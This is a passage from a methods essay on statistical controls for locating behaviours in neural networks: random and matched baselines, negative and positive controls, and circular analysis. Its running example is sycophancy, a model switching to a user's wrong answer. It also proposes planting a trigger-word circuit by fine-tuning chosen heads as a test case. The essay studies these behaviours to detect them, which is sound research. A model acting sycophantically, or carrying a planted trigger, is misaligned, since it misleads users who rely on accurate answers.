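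Experience in genetics gives little reason to expect any one of these statistics to be best. Nguyen, Shafi and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying significantly impacted pathways*, compared 13 methods on 75 data sets from 15 diseases, each with a known target pathway. No method ranked the target pathway in its top 20 in as many as half of the data sets. Most methods, and perhaps all, also gave skewed p-values when there was no real difference to find. A researcher can check her own statistic for this by running it on several hundred random families with the same layers as the real one. About 5 percent of the random families should have p-values below 0.05.

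### Concentration without a family

If a family has an equal share of the effect, the behaviour could be diffuse across the network or concentrated in other components. To tell these cases apart, the researcher needs a measure of how concentrated the behaviour is overall.

Ecologists have such a measure for the diversity of species, called Hill numbers. Morrison (2026), in *The Hill numbers synthesize and generalize measures of trait polygenicity*, applies it to genetic traits, where it gives an effective number of contributing variants. A trait with an effective number of 1,000 is as spread out as one to which 1,000 variants contribute equally. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of component *i* in the total, the Hill number of order *a* is

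*N*<sub>*a*</sub> = (*p*<sub>1</sub><sup>*a*</sup> + *p*<sub>2</sub><sup>*a*</sup> + … + *p*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>1/(1 − *a*)</sup>

The order *a* determines how much small contributions count. Order 0 counts every component that contributes. As *a* approaches 1, the formula approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy, exp(−Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>). Order 2 is 1/Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>2</sup>. As *a* grows without limit, the number approaches 1 divided by the largest share, so only the strongest component counts. Morrison gives the example of 10,000 variants, one of which causes 99 percent of the variation. The Hill number is 10,000 at order 0, 1.16 at order 1 and 1.02 at order 2.

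If two separate groups each contribute half of a trait's variation and each has an effective number (Hill number) of 30, the whole trait has an effective number of 60. Entropy does not double in this way, which is one reason Morrison prefers Hill numbers.

To apply the measure to a network, the researcher can use each head's share of the total movement in the harm score, but she must again allow for noise. The table compares two networks of 144 heads. In the first, every measured effect is noise. In the second, which is measured without noise, 20 heads carry 3 percent each and the others divide the remaining 40 percent equally.

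| Order | Noise only | 20 heads with 3 percent each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144 | 144 |
| 1 | 108 | 81 |
| 2 | 92 | 52 |
| No limit (strongest head only) | about 40 | 33 |

Noise alone produces an effective number of 92 out of 144 at order 2, which might look like mild concentration. To find the noise level in her own data, the researcher can reverse the sign of each question's changes at random before averaging, which cancels any consistent effect and leaves the noise. She then compares the Hill numbers of the real data with those of the randomly sign-reversed data.

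An effective number far below the noise level, with a *C* near 1 for every family, suggests that the behaviour is concentrated in heads she did not name. An effective number close to the noise level, with a *C* of 1.3 and a small p-value, suggests that the behaviour is spread across many heads and only slightly concentrated in the family. This second result may be statistically sound, but it is a weak basis for monitoring or repairing the model through the family's heads.

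Intermediate cases may be uncommon among genetic traits. Morrison describes estimates by O'Connor and Sella for 36 complex traits, most of which were either close to having a single cause or spread over very many variants. We do not know whether harmful behaviours in networks divide in the same way.

### The first test suite for circuits

Shi and colleagues appear to have developed the first formal suite of statistical tests for circuits. They treat a model as a graph, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of those edges. Earlier researchers had reported how closely a circuit matched the full model, but they had no reference point for judging whether a given score was good.

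The suite contains three strict tests, which describe an ideal circuit:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better on a random prompt. The tolerance was 0.1, so the circuit should win on between 40 and 60 percent of prompts.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the performance of the full model.
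- *Minimality*: every edge should matter. To define an edge that does not matter, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded how much the score changed. An edge in the real circuit is unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than this.

Two flexible tests compare the circuit with random circuits. *Sufficiency* tests whether the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour better than random circuits. *Partial necessity* tests whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. The null hypothesis in both tests is that the circuit beats no more than 90 percent of random circuits. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits for each test and used a significance level of 0.05, so a circuit had to beat at least 96 of them.

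They tested six circuits. Two came from transformers built with Tracr, which converts short computer programs into network weights, so the correct circuits were known. One reverses a sequence and the other calculates the proportion of a particular token. The other four came from trained models. GPT-2 small contained the name circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Much smaller models contained the induction circuit, which repeats earlier text, and the docstring circuit, which fills in variable names in descriptions of Python functions.

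| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | passed | passed | passed |
| Induction | failed | passed | passed |
| Docstring | failed | failed | unclear |
| Name | failed | failed | failed |
| Greater-than | failed | failed | failed |

The docstring result is unclear because Shi and colleagues count it as a pass in the main text, but report in an appendix that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differed significantly from irrelevant ones. None of the four circuits from trained models came close to equivalence with the full model. The name circuit did better than the full model on 24 percent of prompts, and the other three did better on 3 to 10 percent.

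Passing the independence test is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes when the test finds no relationship, and a test with too little data will often miss one. The induction circuit was the only circuit from a trained model to pass, and it was tested on 40 sequences of text. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure.

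The circuits did much better against random ones. The name and greater-than circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30 percent. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. This no longer held for the docstring circuit when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model.

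A circuit can outperform random circuits even if some of its parts are unimportant. Shi and colleagues removed edges from the greater-than circuit, starting with the least important, and could discard about half without making the circuit less faithful to the full model. For the name circuit, they could discard about 20 percent of the edges.

Removing more of a network does not always do more damage, which is a warning for tests that remove a whole family. When Shi and colleagues replaced activity with values from a similar prompt, removing the entire model did less damage on the name and greater-than tasks than removing the circuit alone. This did not happen when they replaced activity with zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements of the name circuit, described earlier, show a similar pattern. A family can look important because replacing only part of the network creates a mixture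 of two prompts that the rest of the network handles badly.

For a pre-specified family, the most relevant of the five tests is partial necessity, run as a competitive test against random sets from outside the family. The other tests require properties that concentration does not. For example, a family of copying heads could account for five times its equal share of a harmful behaviour even if it cannot produce the behaviour alone and several of its heads do nothing.

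### What later studies changed

Random comparisons have since become routine in some circuit studies. Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit beat all 100. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how four models represent whether something is alive, tested random connections in place of the circuit and also compared removing the circuit with removing random connections. At the size where the real circuits first reached 85 percent faithfulness, they scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher than the random ones.

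Such large margins suggest that random connections are a weak baseline. Many of them probably don't form a path from input to output, so they could not carry out any task. Shi and colleagues avoided this by building their random circuits from complete paths.

Researchers also need to measure the baseline instead of assuming it is zero. *Query Circuits* (2025) scored circuits on a scale where a useless one should get about 0. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, random circuits scored 0.1 to 0.2, and so did the full model with the discovered circuit removed. A researcher who assumed a baseline of 0 might have concluded that the rest of the model kept some of the ability, when it did no better than a random circuit.

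*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) deals with circuits found by searching. It repeats the entire search on data with shuffled labels to see how good a circuit the search would find by chance. A test of a pre-specified family doesn't need this step because it involves no search.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) chose sets of heads on one group of prompts and tested them on another, against random sets of the same size from the same layers. The test distinguished the named heads from random ones when the replacement activity was an average over matched prompts, the method Wang and colleagues had used. With another choice of replacement activity, it could not distinguish them from random heads, or even from keeping no heads at all. The final set of 189 heads scored a margin of 0.89 on one version of the task when the other heads received activity from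 different prompts, compared with 0.55 for the intact model and −0.64 for a random set. The named heads clearly mattered, but they did the task better than the intact model rather than reproducing its behaviour. The study described populations of heads and did not try to reduce them to a minimal circuit, which is closer to testing a family than a circuit in Shi and colleagues' strict sense.

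## Negative controls

A family of heads can have a larger effect than randomly chosen heads without having any special connection to the harmful behaviour. For example, its heads may be in influential layers, or removing them may damage every kind of answer. Negative controls test these explanations, but each control detects only some errors. The table lists the main controls, with a version of each for the copying heads in the plan for 576 heads.

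| Control | Alternative explanation it tests | Version for the 16 copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of equal size | Removing any heads does damage | 16 heads from anywhere in the model |
| Layer-matched sets | Any heads in those layers would matter | 16 heads, with the same number from each layer |
| Sets matched on activity or norm (size of output) | Removing a head with large output disturbs the model more | Heads from the same layers with similar output size on harmless text |
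| Decoy families | Any specialised head matters more than an unlabelled one | Verb–object heads and bracket heads |
| Unrelated behaviours | Removing the heads makes the model worse at everything | The same questions without the user's objection |
| Harmlessly fine-tuned models | Fine-tuning changes these heads whatever it teaches | A copy of the model fine-tuned on harmless examples |
| Shuffled labels | The analysis finds effects in noise | Right and wrong answers swapped on a random half of the questions |
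| Randomised networks | The network's design produces the result without any training | The whole analysis on a copy with random weights |

### Position, strength and specialisation

Matching random heads by layer can change a baseline considerably. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) studied three models that answer questions about audio recordings, and compared each with a text-only model of the same design. In each model, Das listed the 100 heads whose attention most closely followed a question about one of six speakers or passages. For SALMONN, an audio model with 1,600 heads, the two lists shared 74 heads. Two lists of 100 heads chosen at random from the whole model would share about six, but random lists matched by layer would share about 20, because the listed heads cluster in the middle layers. The observed overlap is still far above chance, but it is about four times the layer-matched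 baseline, compared with twelve times the unmatched one.

Matching controls on activity matters most for sparse autoencoder features, because some are active far more often than others. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested features from four autoencoders, each trained on one layer of a small Pythia model. It labelled each feature with the next token that was most over-represented where the feature was active. It then removed the feature and checked whether predictions of that token worsened more than the model's other predictions. This happened for 45 percent of 405 strongly labelled features, but for only 0.5 percent of control features with matched activity. The labels therefore carried real information, though ablation failed to confirm more than half of them.

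Decoy families, unlike random sets, control for how specialised the heads are. The copying heads have the 16 highest scores of 576 on a particular test, so they are strongly specialised, while a random set consists mostly of heads without a clear role. Specialised heads might matter more for almost any behaviour. If the verb–object heads also beat random sets, the copying heads' result is weak evidence about copying. Two decoys can reveal this problem but cannot rule it out, because a family has a one-in-three chance of ranking first among three by luck. With 59 decoys, the p-value could be as low as 1/60.

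An unrelated behaviour works as a control only if its score can get worse. The model in the plan answers all 600 questions correctly when nobody objects, so the researcher should score its answers by log-probability instead of accuracy. Because of a comparison with an unrelated behaviour, Huang did not describe five influential heads as specialised for copying, even though they had beaten all 1,000 random sets.

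If the harm comes from fine-tuning, the researcher also needs a second copy of the base model, fine-tuned on an equal number of harmless examples in the same format. For a model trained on bad medical advice, these could be good medical advice. She then restores the copying heads' original weights in both copies and compares how much the answers change. Since the second copy has no harm to remove, similar changes would suggest that fine-tuning alters these heads whatever the examples contain.

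### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In its simplest example, a copy of BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions in the network's activity correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative (p < 0.05, uncorrected). A simple classifier trained on the activity also predicted the sentiment with some success.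 The paper cites earlier work in which sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and other causal methods also produced plausible explanations of random networks.

Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations in this example, but it does not help when a result is well above guessing but little better than a random network's. To look for such cases, the study trained classifiers on the trained BERT and on 100 copies with new random weights. On sentiment, every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none differed significantly from the random copies. On parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random copies. The input words already carry much of this information, and random layers preserve it.

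Comparison with a randomised network can also confirm a finding. A third experiment predicted the coordinates of places from the activity of Pythia-160M as it read their names. The control kept the model's trained word representations and randomised everything after them. The word representations alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in coordinates, and the last random layer explained about 38 percent. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added geographic information.

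Researchers can also randomise only part of a system by resetting one block of layers, using a partly trained model or rotating the network's activity at random. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used rotation to test claims that a mapping translates one model's activity into another's. A common similarity score compares the two sets of activity without using the mapping, so it stayed the same after a random rotation destroyed the correspondence. An acceptance rule that relied partly on this score accepted 12 of 20 false mappings. A test that changed one model's activity and checked for the corresponding effect in the other rejected all 20.

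For a pre-specified family, the researcher can apply her labelling rule to a randomised copy of the network. A rule such as "the 16 heads with the highest score" always selects 16 heads, even if none of them copies anything. These heads might still have larger effects than others, perhaps because they are in early layers that everything later depends on. A random network does not write readable answers, so she has to measure its behaviour by the margin between the harmful and harmless answers.

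Shuffling the labels takes less compute because it reuses saved measurements. Swapping the right and wrong answers on a random half of the questions cancels any consistent effect. She repeats this many times, each time comparing the copying heads with random sets. If the copying heads pass at the 0.05 level in far more than 5 percent of the shuffles, their measurement errors probably rise and fall together, as Goeman and Bühlmann found with correlated genes, and the p-value on the real labels is too low.

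### How many random sets to draw

All of these comparisons can use the p-value from the plan, which counts the real result as one of the draws. If the researcher has *B* results from a control, then

*p* = (1 + number of control results at least as large as the real one) / (*B* + 1)

If the family is no different from the control sets, it is equally likely to have any of the *B* + 1 ranks, so its chance of ranking first is 1/(*B* + 1), which is the smallest possible p-value. The table shows this minimum and how many families a researcher could test at an overall level of 0.05, divided equally among them.

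| Random sets | Smallest possible p-value | Families she can test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.048 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 5 |
| 250 | 0.0040 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 50 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 500 |

Estimating a p-value near the threshold also takes more draws than the floor requires. If 5 percent of all possible random sets would beat the family, an estimate of that percentage is typically off by about 2 percentage points with 100 draws and about 0.2 points with 9,999.

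Many studies compare the heads they select with a single random set. Das tested the risk of doing this by pushing the attention of selected heads towards one speaker and checking whether the model then described that speaker. In the audio model Ultravox, a group of 29 selected heads succeeded on 38 percent of trials. Five random sets of 29 heads, all with the same number in each layer, succeeded on between 0.8 and 65 percent, so comparing with only one of them could have made the selected heads look far better or far worse than chance. In another model, Qwen2-Audio, five random sets of 34 heads ranged only from 13.3 to 15.8 percent, and Das could not explain the difference between the models.

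*Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports a similar case. Its original random control set of heads for Pythia 1B gave a value of 36 percent, but eight new sets averaged 8 percent. In OLMo 1B, the sets' values were within about one percentage point of each other. Resampling the prompts would not reveal this problem, because the variation comes from which heads are in the control set.

### Random genes that predict survival

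Cancer researchers often argue that a biological process matters in a disease because the activity of its genes predicts how long patients live. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested this argument on 295 patients. They first took three sets of genes, called signatures, that had no apparent connection to cancer, and found that all three significantly predicted survival. The signatures came from the effect of laughing after a meal, the brains of socially defeated mice, and differences between skin cells from different parts of the body.

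They then tested 1,890 signatures from a public database covering all of biomedicine, and 67 percent predicted survival at p < 0.05. When they replaced each signature with the same number of random genes, 77 percent of the random signatures did. The chance of a significant result also rose with the number of genes, and more than 90 percent of random signatures with over 100 genes were significant.

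These random signatures do predict survival, so they are not false positives in the usual sense. The activity of 58 percent of the measured genes tracks how fast the tumour's cells are dividing, which strongly predicts survival. Almost any large set of genes therefore reflects the division rate. The ordinary p-value tests a signature against no association with survival, which is the wrong baseline for a claim about one particular process.

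Venet and colleagues also compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random ones. Only 18 had a stronger association with outcome than the best 5 percent of random signatures, and 11 did worse than the median random signature. In a language model, the residual stream that all heads share may act as a similar common cause. A significant effect alone therefore doesn't show that a family of heads is specifically involved in a behaviour, just as the laughter signature's significant association with outcome didn't show that it was specifically related to breast cancer.

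*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* raises several objections to Venet and colleagues' analysis. The three unrelated signatures had fairly weak associations, with death rates in the worse group about 1.8 to 2.4 times those in the other. Venet and colleagues tested these three in only one set of patients. They also accepted associations in either direction. Accepting only the direction that a biological theory predicts would halve the number of chance successes.

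Even half of 77 percent is far more than 5 percent. Venet and colleagues also repeated the wider analysis with a second group of patients and a second measure of outcome. Across the four combinations of group and measure, 45 to 67 percent of the database signatures were significant, and at most 40 percent of the published ones beat the best 5 percent of random signatures. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* later drew 48,000 random signatures from the first group's data and supported the original result. The objections are still good reasons to predict a direction in advance and to test a family on more than one set of prompts.

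### Two controls with different verdicts

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested the same heads against two kinds of matched control. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, and looked for heads that attend to the part of an image a question is about. To find these heads, they asked the model about one picture in a strip of six and recorded how much each head attended to that picture.

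They varied three parts of this search. The question identified the picture by its position or by a description, such as "Find the truck." The attention came from the last token of the prompt, from the tokens of the question or from the model's answer. The pictures were comics or photographs. The 12 combinations gave 12 lists of 100 heads, which they tested in two ways:

- *Steering* forces the heads to attend to one photograph in a grid of four. The score is how much more likely the right answer becomes when they attend to the correct photograph instead of a wrong one.
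- *Masking* stops the heads from attending to the image at all. The score is the drop in the probability of the right answer, minus the drop on an image that does not show the answer.

Each list of heads had two groups of controls. The first was 20 random sets of heads from the same layers. The second was another 20 sets that also matched each head on how much attention it paid to images in general, with heads divided into five bands on that measure.

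| Lists that beat all 20 random sets | Matched on layer | Matched on layer and attention |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Masking | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Four of the 12 lists beat the second control, so a researcher who had used only that control could have reported them as lists of steering heads. None beat the first control, even though it matches on fewer properties. Steering scores varied widely between random sets, from −0.34 to 0.84 among the layer-matched ones, so 20 draws give only a rough picture of what chance can produce. By chance alone, about 0.6 of the 12 lists would beat all 20 equivalent sets. Four is more than that, but the lists share many heads, so they are not 12 independent tests. None of the four would remain significant after correction for 12 tests.

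The masking results were much more stable because the random sets all scored close to zero. Even so, 20 draws were too few for any result to remain significant after the correction. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 250 layer-matched sets for the two strongest lists, which scored 0.116 and 0.126. Both lists scored higher than all 250 sets, giving a p-value of 0.004, or 0.048 after multiplying by 12. Their scores were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random sets' average.

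When the scores of random sets vary very little, a trivial effect can also be statistically significant. In a second masking experiment, where the highest possible score was 0.716, one list scored only 0.001 but still beat all 100 random sets, which scored even closer to zero. Papers therefore need to report the effect size alongside the p-value.

Kadir and Sonntag found a weakness in their own control for general damage. It used images that did not show the answer, so the model was already guessing and masking could hardly make it worse. They replaced it with questions that the model could answer from the text alone. To check that the new control could detect damage, they masked several groups of heads from the text, and the probability of the right answer fell by 23 to 78 percentage points for all but one group. The same groups, the largest of which had 400 heads, scored at most 0.025 on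 the original masking test when masked from the image, compared with 0.125 for one of the strongest lists. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain that list's result.

Steering may have failed to distinguish the chosen heads from random ones because the intervention was too strong. The main experiments followed earlier work in using an extremely strong intervention. In a small pilot with a much weaker one, the two lists with the strongest masking results scored 0.87 and 0.79 on steering and beat all five random sets they were compared with. With only five random sets, the p-value cannot be below 1/6, so this is only a hint that the strong intervention had hidden a real difference.

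### Controls that match too much

A control can share so much with the tested family that it hides a real effect, which statisticians call over-matching. In Das's study, for example, 66 of the 100 heads chosen in Qwen2-Audio also appeared on the text model's list, and Das tested whether these shared heads mattered more than the other 34. The shared heads steered the model correctly on 97.5 percent of trials, compared with 93.6 percent for random sets of 66 drawn from the same 100. The small difference suggests that being shared hardly matters, but every random set necessarily included at least 32 of the shared heads.

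But any 66 heads from that hundred must include at least 32 shared ones, and on average about two-thirds are shared, so the control heads mostly had the property being tested. Das made a sharper comparison using the 34 heads that were not shared, which succeeded on only 27.5 percent of trials. Random sets of 34 from the same hundred, again about two-thirds shared, averaged 64.4 percent. This gap was 37 points, compared with 4 in the first comparison. The evidence is still inconclusive, because Das drew only three random sets for each comparison, and both results were reversed in SALMONN, where the shared heads did worse than their controls and the heads that were not shared did better than theirs.

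Layer matching causes the same problem when a family fills much of a layer. Suppose eight of the 16 heads in one layer are copying heads. If the researcher excludes them from her control sets, every draw of eight heads from that layer is the same. If she allows them, an average control set contains four of the copying heads, and the difference between family and control shrinks. She could draw from neighbouring layers as well, or conclude that she cannot separate the family's effect from its layer's with this data.

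Matching can also remove part of the mechanism. When Venet and colleagues adjusted their data for the rate of cell division, almost all the signatures lost most of their association with survival. To check that the adjustment had not simply damaged the data, they shuffled the cell-division values among patients and adjusted again, and the associations remained intact. But if one of these signatures reflects a process that kills patients by making tumour cells divide faster, adjusting for cell division would remove its real effect along with the spurious ones.

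Matching copying heads with heads that pay equal attention to the user's wrong answer would be the same mistake, because many of those heads could be copying the answer too. *ObserverBench* (2026) matches on more suitable properties. It pairs each of eight heads that retrieve information from a prompt with a control head from the same layer and the same group of heads that share part of their computation. The control head also has a similar output size and similarly selective attention. The study deliberately did not match heads on their measured effects, because that would have removed the difference it was meant to detect.

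The researcher has to decide in her plan whether a property is a rival explanation or part of the mechanism, because the answer depends on the hypothesis. She can name one control as primary and report looser and stricter versions beside it. If the effect disappears only under the strictest version, readers can judge whether that version removed the effect by matching on part of the mechanism.

### Planting a circuit

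Negative controls can reveal a false positive, but they cannot show that the test would find a real effect, because a test that never finds anything passes every negative control. The researcher therefore also needs a positive control, a case where she knows the effect is present. One part of *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested criteria for accepting simplified descriptions of physical systems. The criteria rejected all 72 useless descriptions, which would have meant little if they had not also accepted all 24 correct ones. When a program had to estimate the correct descriptions from data, the criteria accepted only 17 of 24.

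Hand-built networks, such as the two that Shi and colleagues tested, are one kind of positive control. A more realistic option is to plant a circuit in the model under study. For example, the researcher could fine-tune only the weights of her 16 copying heads until the model gives the user's wrong answer whenever the prompt contains a certain rare word. Since nothing else has changed, restoring the original weights removes the planted behaviour completely. She then runs the whole test, including the labelling, on prompts containing that word. If the copying heads fail this test, she can't conclude anything from their failure on ordinary sycophancy.

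She can repeat this with fewer heads or less training to find the weakest circuit the test detects. Before that, she can check the statistics alone by adding a fixed amount to the saved effects of 16 random heads. By the earlier formula for family size, a test with a threshold of 1/60 would detect an addition of 0.85 times the typical spread in effects between heads about 90 percent of the time, and an addition half that size only about a third of the time.

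A test's sensitivity may also vary between layers of the same model. In the autoencoder study, ablation confirmed 24 percent of the labelled features in layer 4 of Pythia-160M and 54 percent in layer 8. The labels in layer 4 may be worse, or ablation may be a less sensitive test there. Only a positive control in each layer can distinguish these explanations.

Researchers can use known circuits to detect faulty scores as well as insensitive ones. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) used InterpBench, a collection of small models with known mechanisms, to check the scores used to choose between circuits. In the most striking cases, a circuit scored higher than the known one even though it reproduced the model's behaviour less well.

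A planted circuit may be easier to find than a natural one. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) acknowledges this about its own planted example, which relied on the assumptions that only a few interactions mattered and that the analysis included them. A natural behaviour may have backups or spread across many heads, so the researcher should plant at least one circuit with a backup outside the family.

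*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends reading a failed test as "not established", because the test covers only one intervention, at one place and one strength. Positive controls allow a somewhat stronger conclusion. If the test reliably finds planted circuits that carry a tenth of the behaviour but the copying heads fail it, the heads probably carry less than a tenth, provided they are no harder to detect than the planted circuits.

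## Comparing named families with groupings found afterwards

The last step is to search the whole network for the group of components with the largest effect and compare it with the families named at the start. The comparison is unfair if the researcher scores both on the prompts used in the search, because the researcher chose the group for its effect on those prompts.

### How much a search exaggerates

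If 144 heads have no effect on harmful advice and each is measured with the same standard error, the highest measurement will be about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average, and the five highest will average about 2.2. When the researcher measures the same five heads on new prompts, their measurements will average about zero.

The standard error of an average of five measurements is smaller than that of a single measurement by a factor of √5. If these five heads had been named in advance, an average of 2.2 would be almost five standard errors above zero, which would happen by chance less than once in a million experiments. But the heads were chosen by sorting, so an average of 2.2 is expected even if none of them has an effect.

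The exaggeration is smaller when some heads have real effects. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how far the best-measured of several candidates overstates its true effect:

overstatement = (1 − *h*<sup>2</sup>) σ κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, *h*<sup>2</sup> is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between heads, and κ is the average maximum of as many draws from a standard normal distribution as there are heads (2.6 for 144 heads). If the heads' real effects vary as much as the noise does, *h*<sup>2</sup> is 0.5, and half of the best head's measured lead over the average head is noise. Using four times as many prompts halves the standard deviation of the noise and raises *h*<sup>2</sup> to 0.8, so a fifth of the measured lead is noise.

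Naming a family in advance does not prevent the related bias that arises when researchers publish only favourable results. Suppose that removing a family truly moves the score by one standard error in the wrong direction, but researchers publish only when the measured effect goes the right way. By the same paper's calculation, the published results would overstate the effect by 1.53 standard errors on average, so the family would appear to work, with an average effect of about half a standard error. Researchers therefore have to report the families that failed as well.

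Dividing components into groups can bias results in the same way as picking the best ones. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who split neurons by their starting activity and then find that the groups respond differently. Similarly, a researcher might label heads as promoters or suppressors of harm according to the sign of their measured effect. If she uses the same prompts to label the heads and to average their effects, the promoters will average 0.8 standard errors above zero and the suppressors 0.8 below, even if every effect is noise.

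### Double dipping in neuroscience

Neuroscientists call this error circular analysis, or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, demonstrated it with scans of people judging whether pictured objects were animate or, in a second task, whether they were pleasant. They used all the scans to select voxels, small volumes of the brain, whose activity differed between conditions. They then trained a classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. It identified both the type of object and the task with over 90 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

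The same analysis did equally well on random numbers. Splitting the scans had not helped, because both halves had been used to choose the voxels. Choosing voxels without the test data reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. On the real scans, it also reduced accuracy for the task to chance, but accuracy for the type of object fell only to about 75 percent and remained significant.

In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that was equally active in two conditions, A and B. They located it by comparing A with a resting condition, then used the same data to compare A with B. The region appeared significantly more active in A in 20 of 100 simulations, when a correct test would give about five. Similarly, if interpretability researchers choose heads for their effect on sycophancy, then use the same data to compare that effect with the effect on arithmetic,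 heads that affect both equally can look specific to sycophancy.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. At least 57, or 42 percent, contained a circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since some distortions may have been small or irrelevant to those claims.

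A later essay, *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, examined a different error, which is testing a new idea against a null model that leaves out what the field already knew. It found this error in 56 percent of the studies it evaluated and estimated that it had affected more than 3,000 studies over a decade. Because the errors differ, these figures do not update the earlier one. In the essay's worked example, a feature of a toy brain network scored 3.02. Random networks that kept each region's number of connections had a median score of 2.72 (p < 0.01), but those that also kept the known clusters of regions had a median of 3.00 (p = 0.36).

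Fresh data would not correct this second error, because the feature would probably outperform the weak null model again. A test on held-out prompts therefore still needs layer-matched random sets for comparison.

### A fair comparison

In the plan for 576 heads, the comparison between the 16 copying heads and the best 16 heads that a search can find could run as follows:

1. Before running the 600 questions, the researcher assigns 300 at random to a selection half and 300 to a test half. Different wordings of one question go into the same half.
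2. She searches the selection half for the 16 heads whose replacement by their average output most reduces switching to the user's wrong answer. The size of the group, the intervention and the predicted direction are the same as for the copying heads.
3. She measures both groups on the test half and compares each with its own layer-matched random sets.
4. She resamples the test questions, as in the competitive test, to see how much the difference between the groups varies.
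5. She creates null data by shuffling the labels, as in the negative controls, and repeats the whole search and evaluation many times.
6. She exchanges the two halves and searches again, which gives a second group of 16.

She has already saved every head's effect on every question, so the extra steps need only arithmetic. The main test of the copying heads still uses all 600 questions, because she chose those heads without using any of the questions.

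Each group needs its own matched random sets because the search may find heads in different layers. Alam (2026) ran into this problem in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* when testing a published rule for finding heads that cause social bias. In one model, the heads selected by two ways of applying the rule had average layers of 15.8 and 11.5, so Alam did not rank the second group against random sets drawn to match the first.

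On the null data, the group the search finds should have an average effect of zero on the test half. If its effect is consistently above zero, information about the test half has leaked into the selection. This check would have exposed the analysis that decoded random numbers with over 90 percent accuracy.

The final step evaluates the search procedure by comparing the groups it finds on each half of the data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's effect varies greatly between inputs and that small changes in the data can produce very different circuits. If the two groups share only four of their 16 heads but each does well on the half not used to select it, the search reliably finds heads that matter, but exactly which heads it lists means little.

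In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) applied much of this procedure to a form of sycophancy. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", and counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the cued one. They then restored each attention head's activity from the prompt without the cue, and ranked the heads by how many switches this reversed. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, restoring the top eight heads together reversed 69 to 92 percent of held-out switches, while restoring random sets of eight reversed at most 8 percent. In one of the three models, a fifth of the held-out switches had also been used to choose the heads.

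They also tried a harder split, leaving out one of the four types of cue during the search. These types included a fake earlier answer attributed to the model and an irrelevant fact about the wrong option. In the two models they tested, the heads they found still reversed 60 to 98 percent of the switches caused by the omitted type. Leaving out a whole type of prompt can show whether a group works beyond the prompts' shared wording, which a random split of similar prompts cannot.

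Splitting the prompts into search and held-out sets cannot correct a faulty score. The bias rule that Alam tested uses the same judge's label to choose heads and to evaluate them. Under one type of prompt, the label "unfair" matched the mention of a social group in 59 of 60 answers, so heads chosen by the label might be involved in naming groups rather than in bias. The held-out answers would have the same problem, which favours the post hoc group of heads because the named family was not fitted to the judge. A second score not used in the search, such as human grades, would make the comparison fairer.

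### How to read the outcomes

The comparison has four possible outcomes.

| | Post hoc group beats its random sets | Post hoc group does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Copying heads beat theirs** | Concentrated at least partly in copying heads | Concentrated in copying heads, but too weakly in each one for the search to find them |
| **Copying heads do not** | Concentrated, but not where the annotation said | Diffuse, hidden by backup heads or too weak to detect |

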